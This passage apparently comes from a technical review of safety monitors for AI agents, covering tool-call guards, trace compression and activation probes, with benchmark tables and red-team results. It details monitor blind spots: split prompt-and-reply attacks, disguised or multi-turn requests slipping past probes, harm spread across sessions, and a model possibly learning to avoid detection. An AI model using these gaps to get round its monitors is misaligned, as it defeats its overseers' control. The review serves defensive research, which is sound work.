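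The three sizes of Qwen3Guard did about equally well on the full sequences, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that training data matters more than model size. UniGuard's results also suggest this. However, every task in AgentHazard is harmful, as every pair in MSTS was, so the test does not measure false alarms.

The agent's own actions reveal more than the instructions do. In a separate experiment, an AI judge read the traces of agents built on one Qwen coding model. It marked 23% to 34% of them harmful after the first step, depending on the software that ran the agent, and 45% to 68% after three steps. The judge knew the harmful objective, which no real monitor would, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Still, a monitor that waits until the task is finished may be too late to prevent much of the damage.

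### Before the tool call or after the task

A guard can judge a finished trace or check each tool call before the agent makes it. Mou and colleagues write the second option as

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)$$

At step *t*, the guard receives the user's request *u*, the tool descriptions *T*, the history *H* of earlier calls and results, and the proposed call *a*, and returns a verdict *y*. A judge of the finished trace also has the steps after *t*, but the guard can stop a payment before the money leaves.

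Being good at one of these doesn't make a guard good at the other. Zheng and colleagues ran the same guards on both tasks. The table gives F1:

| Guard model | Trained to judge | ATBench | Average of three trace tests | Tool calls: planted instructions | Tool calls: harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 16.4 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Finished traces | 68.8 | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 |
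| TS-Guard 7B | Tool calls | 21.8 | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 |
| StepGuard 4B | Both | 71.2 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | General use | 69.8 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls from 83.5 on tool calls to 21.8 on ATBench. Llama Guard 3 scores poorly on most of these tests but beats every newer guard in the table on tool calls that follow from a harmful request. An operator who replaced it with a guard for agents could catch fewer plainly hostile users. Llama Guard 3's F1 on ATBench is more than twice what Li and colleagues found, which suggests that small differences in set-up can change these scores a lot.

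StepGuard was trained on synthetic traces that start the same way and then split at one risky step. The agent takes the unsafe action in one branch, refuses in another, and notices the risk and finishes the task safely in a third. A further trace uses the same tools for an innocent task, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

These traces follow ATBench's list of risks, which gives StepGuard an advantage on that test. To see how much StepGuard depended on the list, Zheng and colleagues trained a version on only two of the eight sources of risk. That version scored 78.1 on the other six, compared with 80.7 for a version trained on all eight and 35.6 for the untrained model.

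StepGuard's error analysis shows that guards with similar aims make very different mistakes. AgentDoG was right on 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard was right on 94.4% of safe examples and 74.7% of unsafe ones. Each also changed its verdict more often on the group it judged less accurately. To reduce this imbalance, StepGuard's training gave more weight to whichever group it was currently getting wrong more often. This cut the gap between the two accuracies from 13 points with the standard training method to 8. In one test with a working agent, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

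Mou and colleagues' figures imply that TS-Guard wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe calls in the AgentDojo set. At that rate, if errors were independent, a harmless task with nine calls would have about an even chance of at least one false alarm. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, because many traces in the set contain planted instructions that can make a safe call look suspicious. GPT-4o, used as a guard, caught every unsafe call in the set but flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

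The system's response to an alarm can reduce the damage. Mou and colleagues compared stopping the agent with sending it the guard's explanation and letting it try again. Without a guard, attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded 56% of the time, and the agent completed 27% of its users' tasks. Stopping the agent cut successful attacks to about 1% but lowered completed tasks to 21%. With feedback, attacks succeeded about as rarely, and the agent completed 43% of tasks because it could drop the planted instruction and return to its real task.

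In a test of planted instructions with a different agent, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. Sharing the analysis assumes that the agent has been misled and would otherwise act safely. A hostile user could benefit from an explanation of what triggered the guard, so it would be better to keep that explanation out of the reply.

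StepGuard's results were least convincing against harmful users. On AgentHarm, it lowered the agent's score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.9% to 52.8%. That is a large loss for most businesses, though none of the other guards in the comparison had a clearly better balance between preventing harm and completing harmless tasks.

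### Compressing a long trace

An agent may work for hours and leave a trace with hundreds of tool calls, in which only a few steps suggest that something is wrong. One way to track those steps is to keep a running summary. MAGE, a system that Hong and colleagues use for comparison, does this by storing safety information in a fixed-size memory and updating it at each step. The drawback is that it must select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

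A summary of an agent's trace can easily omit the evidence of harm. In one ATBench trace, an agent looks up the account of a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions and sends $150 to it, but the account belongs to Global Payouts Inc. "The agent found the supplier's account and made the payment" would be a fair summary, but it omits the mismatch between the two names, which is the only sign of trouble.

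*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead compresses the trace after it is complete. A language model, the compressor, processes the whole trace followed by 16 trainable markers. Each marker can draw on any part of the trace, so an early permission can affect the same marker as the later action that abused it. The compressor's internal states at the 16 markers form a compact record of the evidence. The compressor is part of the guard, whereas an activation probe reads the internal states of the agent's own model.

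A second model, the reader, then receives the full trace with the compact record attached and estimates the probability that the trace is unsafe. The team kept the original text because 16 markers can't hold every name and number in a long trace. The record is meant to point the reader to the important parts, and the reader can still find the mismatched account in the text.

On LongSafety, a test with increasingly long conversations, MAGE's safety rate fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. TRACE's benefit was smaller on short traces. It improved accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning of the same models by 5 to 13 points on ASSEBench, a test of agents' interaction records, but by less than 3 points on R-Judge.

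This kind of compression still requires both models to process the full trace, so the trace has to fit in each model's context window, and the operator pays for two passes. TRACE also runs only after the agent has finished, while MAGE can raise an alarm as the agent works.

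## Monitors that read the model's internal states

A guard that judges an agent's trace as text has to process the whole trace, although the agent's own model has already done so. A monitor could instead reuse the model's activations, which are the lists of thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of one) as the model reads or writes. The model computes activations for all the content it processes, including images and web pages returned by tools, so a check on the activations might cover every channel without a separate reader for each.

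Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a monitor of this kind. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns a model's activations into a probability of harm. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For the token at position *t*,

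$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The function σ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only three activations per token, and training had produced the weights (1, 0.5, 2) and the constant −3. A token with activations (0.8, −0.2, 1.5) scores 0.8 − 0.1 + 3 − 3 = 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of 67%. A token with activations (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) scores −2.3, or 9%.

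One odd token could trigger a false alarm, so Anthropic's probe averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training and uses a similar running average afterwards. If one token scores 4 and the other 15 score −3 each, the average is about −2.6, which gives a probability of 7%. The odd token alone would give 98%.

Training has a further difficulty. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so a polite greeting at the start of a harmful exchange has the label "harmful" too. To avoid teaching the probe that greetings are dangerous, Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's training loss by its current averaged score *z*:

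$$\text{weight}_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

If two tokens in an exchange score −3 and 2, the second gets over 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give a greeting a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting results in a heavy penalty for a high score on any token.

Probes add very little computation because they use activations the model has already produced. A probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

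### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Testers got past it by making the prompt and the reply each look harmless alone. As with the separate checks on the rooftop photograph and its sentence, both classifiers could produce reasonable results and still miss the harm.

An *exchange classifier* judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply repeatedly as the model writes it. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier also worked well on full exchanges, so Anthropic didn't need a special training method. But running this larger classifier on the replies increased the compute used by the safeguards by 50%.

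The next version cut the cost by adding a smaller classifier that screened everything and passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

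The probe's score still counts toward the decision because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier caught more attacks than using either alone. Using only the probe would have been a poor choice because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

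### What the tests support

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. Of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier and the system flagged about 50, or 0.05%. Anthropic's 2025 report on the original system gave a flag rate of 0.38%.

They also paid outside testers up to $35,000 to find a single method that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that works on at least six of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table compares four systems:

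| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Replacing the small classifier with a probe accounts for a factor of about eight, and newer models and more efficient software contributed to the rest. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7% for the original system.

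The probe doesn't explain the fall in refusals. Anthropic's later version of the two-classifier design already refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the system without a probe refused less than the one with it. The flag rate counts every exchange the system would refuse, so a few of the 50 may have been real attacks.

The evidence on robustness is limited, despite the many hours of testing. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. If the new system were no better than the two-classifier design, they would have found between three and four on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

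No tester found a universal bypass, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. Testers in the same programme hadn't found one for the previous system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Finding none in 1,700 hours therefore suggests that a universal bypass takes a lot of effort to find, but doesn't prove that none exists.

### Does a probe solve the coverage problem?

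A probe can raise coverage in the detection-rate formula to 100% for everything the protected model processes, but the detection rate also depends on recall, which may differ between channels. Cunningham and colleagues give no separate results for images, files or tool outputs. The month of production traffic may have included all three, but a flag rate doesn't measure what the system missed.

A probe trained on text will work on pictures only if a harmful picture changes the activations in roughly the same way as a harmful sentence. This is plausible because a model has to relate words to images to answer questions about images. But the probe's weights come from its training examples, and the model may represent a photographed diagram differently from a typed recipe. A developer could test this by putting the same harmful requests into text, pictures, recordings and tool results, training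 the probe on the text alone, and measuring its recall on each of the others.

If the probe does fail on images, the rest of Anthropic's system won't catch what it misses, because the second classifier judges only what the probe passes on. The second classifier can also cancel a correct alarm from the probe. For example, if the probe gives a harmful image a score of 3, but the second classifier can read only text and gives the exchange −4, the combined score is −0.15, just under an even chance of harm. Both the probe and the second classifier therefore need testing in each channel.

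Even so, a probe has one advantage over a separate guard, which may understand less than the model it protects. A probe avoids this gap because it reads the model's own activations. If the model misreads an image, the probe will probably miss the harm, but the model's answer is also less likely to be useful to the person who asked.

A probe misses any content that isn't in the activations it reads. If a separate program draws a picture, the language model's activations include the request but not the picture. A probe that reads only the user's prompt also misses what the model adds in its reply. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check only inputs, and Kramár and colleagues leave outputs to future work.

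### From short prompts to long ones

Kramár and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on short text could detect attacks in long inputs. They used the probe to score every stretch of ten tokens and kept the highest score. Harmless text elsewhere can't lower that score, so dilution matters much less than when scores are averaged over the whole text, which misses almost every long attack. The probe missed 3.0% of long attacks, compared with 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

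The probe did worse when the request itself changed. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, although its training data included such conversations, and Flash missed 14%. When another model had rewritten the requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations will be much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. The Gemini results are a reason for caution about that claim, at least for probes applied to prompts, and the researchers write that their methods don't much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

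A probe and a text-reading guard can again do better together. Google DeepMind researchers used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest, about 8% of cases, to Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes on collections of harmful prompts that were left out of their training data, which is a demanding test. But all the prompts were in the style of a chat, and the paper describes any extension to tool-call transcripts or formatted material such as tables and code as a conjecture.

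### A probe on an agent at work

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for agents, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their company, Reflection AI, trained it on the activations of its own model, Beam, using about a million labelled chunks of agents' traces, each a single request, action or explanation. The probe has a small memory that it updates at every token, so earlier steps can affect its score for the current one.

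The comparison below is with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that the researchers used as a text-reading monitor. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a separate set of examples.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful traces caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless traces flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

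The probe is much better than the other monitor at finding where in a trace the harm occurs. The two detect whether a trace contains any misuse almost equally well, because one flagged chunk is enough. Location matters to an operator who wants to stop a harmful command but let a refusal or a harmless step continue. Even so, in 28% of harmful traces the probe raised its first alarm only after the first harmful chunk had passed, and in another 6% it never raised one.

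Part of the probe's lead comes from being trained on data from the same sources as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On single requests about cyberattacks, the text-reading monitors did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

Of the probe tests, this one comes closest to covering the missing channels because its traces contain tool results, but the team scored only users' requests and the agent's own work. A tool result could influence the score of the next step, but the team did not report recall for harmful content inside tool results. The study concerns hostile users, so it also provides little evidence about instructions planted by a third party.

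The probe caught 97.8% of harmful traces from the team's synthetic campaign, 92.5% of those from real deployments and 89.8% of those from the security company Gray Swan. It also wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless Gray Swan traces, although that figure is very uncertain.

### Two kinds of harm, two directions

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, September 2026) gives a more specific reason why a probe may not transfer. It distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in the words, from unsafe tool use, which depends on context. If a user asks an agent to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may be unsafe even if the supplier and amount are correct.

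To isolate unsafe tool use, one experiment used 180 pairs of traces with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In one unsafe version, an agent passes a user's password to a tool whose description no longer indicates which field is for the username and which is for the password. Three text-reading guards did no better than chance at identifying the unsafe trace in each pair, but a simple readout of the same guards' activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. When the damaged description belonged to a tool the agent never used, the accuracy of a readout from a general-purpose model fell to about 54%, close to chance, so the readout wasn't just detecting untidy descriptions.

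The guards' internal states therefore contained the information, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. It was clearest in the middle layers and weaker in the last layer, which a guard uses to produce its answer.

The two kinds of harm also changed the activations in nearly perpendicular directions. A linear probe measures movement along one direction, *w*. If unsafe tool use moves the activations *h* at a right angle to *w*, then *w · h* and the probe's score stay the same. A probe trained only on harmful chat messages could therefore process every tool call and still miss unsafe tool use.

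Jiao and Anderson then trained a monitor, TACIT, on both kinds. It runs the trace through a separate model and applies a probe to that model's activations. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe traces, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. AgentDoG, the guard trained to read agents' traces as text, had the highest average score of the three guards they tested.

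| Test | TACIT, trained partly on this test's data | TACIT, trained only on the other five | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **65.7** | **61.1** |

These results are for the most elaborate of three versions. A plain linear probe averaged 80.7 when trained on data from all six tests and 62.6 when data from the test being scored was left out, so it was barely ahead of AgentDoG on unfamiliar material.

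The 20-point drop between the first two columns is the best measure here of how much a readout depends on having been trained on similar data. On AgentDojo, where an attacker plants instructions in tool results, TACIT's score fell from 76.9 to 56.2, close to Llama Guard 3's 54.8. Reading activations helped a great deal when the training data resembled the test data, but training still required examples of each kind of attack.

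TACIT also lacks the coverage that makes Anthropic's approach attractive, because it doesn't read the monitored agent's activations and can evaluate only what the operator sends it. It reads at most 16,384 tokens and drops the middle of anything longer. Its advantage is that operators can use it on agents whose internals they can't access.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced its own version, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse. In two models of that family, Sol and Terra, classifiers for sensitive subjects can intervene while the model is working. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system pauses the output when the activations suggest harmful content, and a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. That would add a third component to the two-tier monitor OpenAI already used.

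OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much the activation classifiers contribute. It also doesn't measure recall, because blocking more harmless work would also increase the amount of "potentially harmful" activity blocked. OpenAI acknowledges the inconvenience to ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

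Alfano and colleagues list OpenAI's probe as trained on labels for whole turns, while their Reflection AI probe uses labels for individual chunks. The difference could matter for agents, whose turns can contain many steps. In Alfano and colleagues' experiments, probes trained with one label per trace were slightly better than those trained on chunk labels at recognising harmful traces, but much worse at finding the harmful part. The experiments didn't include labels for whole turns, which fall between trace and chunk labels.

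### Access, retraining and divided harm

Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe to it. A bank that uses Claude through an API can screen the text going in and out, but it can't read the model's activations and must rely on Anthropic's monitor.

A probe is also specific to one model. Beam's layers have 5,120 activations per token and those of TACIT's smaller model have 2,560, so a probe's weights for one wouldn't fit the other. Further training can change what the activations mean without changing their number, and the old probe would still produce normal-looking scores. Developers should therefore retest a probe after every update to the model. Refitting takes fairly little work if the labelled examples are still available. Alfano and colleagues ran recorded traces from other models through Beam to obtain its activations, and Jiao and Anderson trained their simplest probe in about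 20 minutes.

Attackers can also adapt. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had received no feedback from the probe. It is also unclear whether a model could learn to avoid detection, especially if a developer used the probe's scores in training.

Monitors that read internal states still miss harm divided among sessions. Reflection AI's probe resets its memory at the start of each conversation, so it cannot connect the parts of a project that a user spreads over ten conversations. OpenAI gives its monitors wider context for high-risk accounts, but this helps only after OpenAI has identified the account as high-risk. If the user does half the project with another company's model, each company's probe can read only the half done with its own model.
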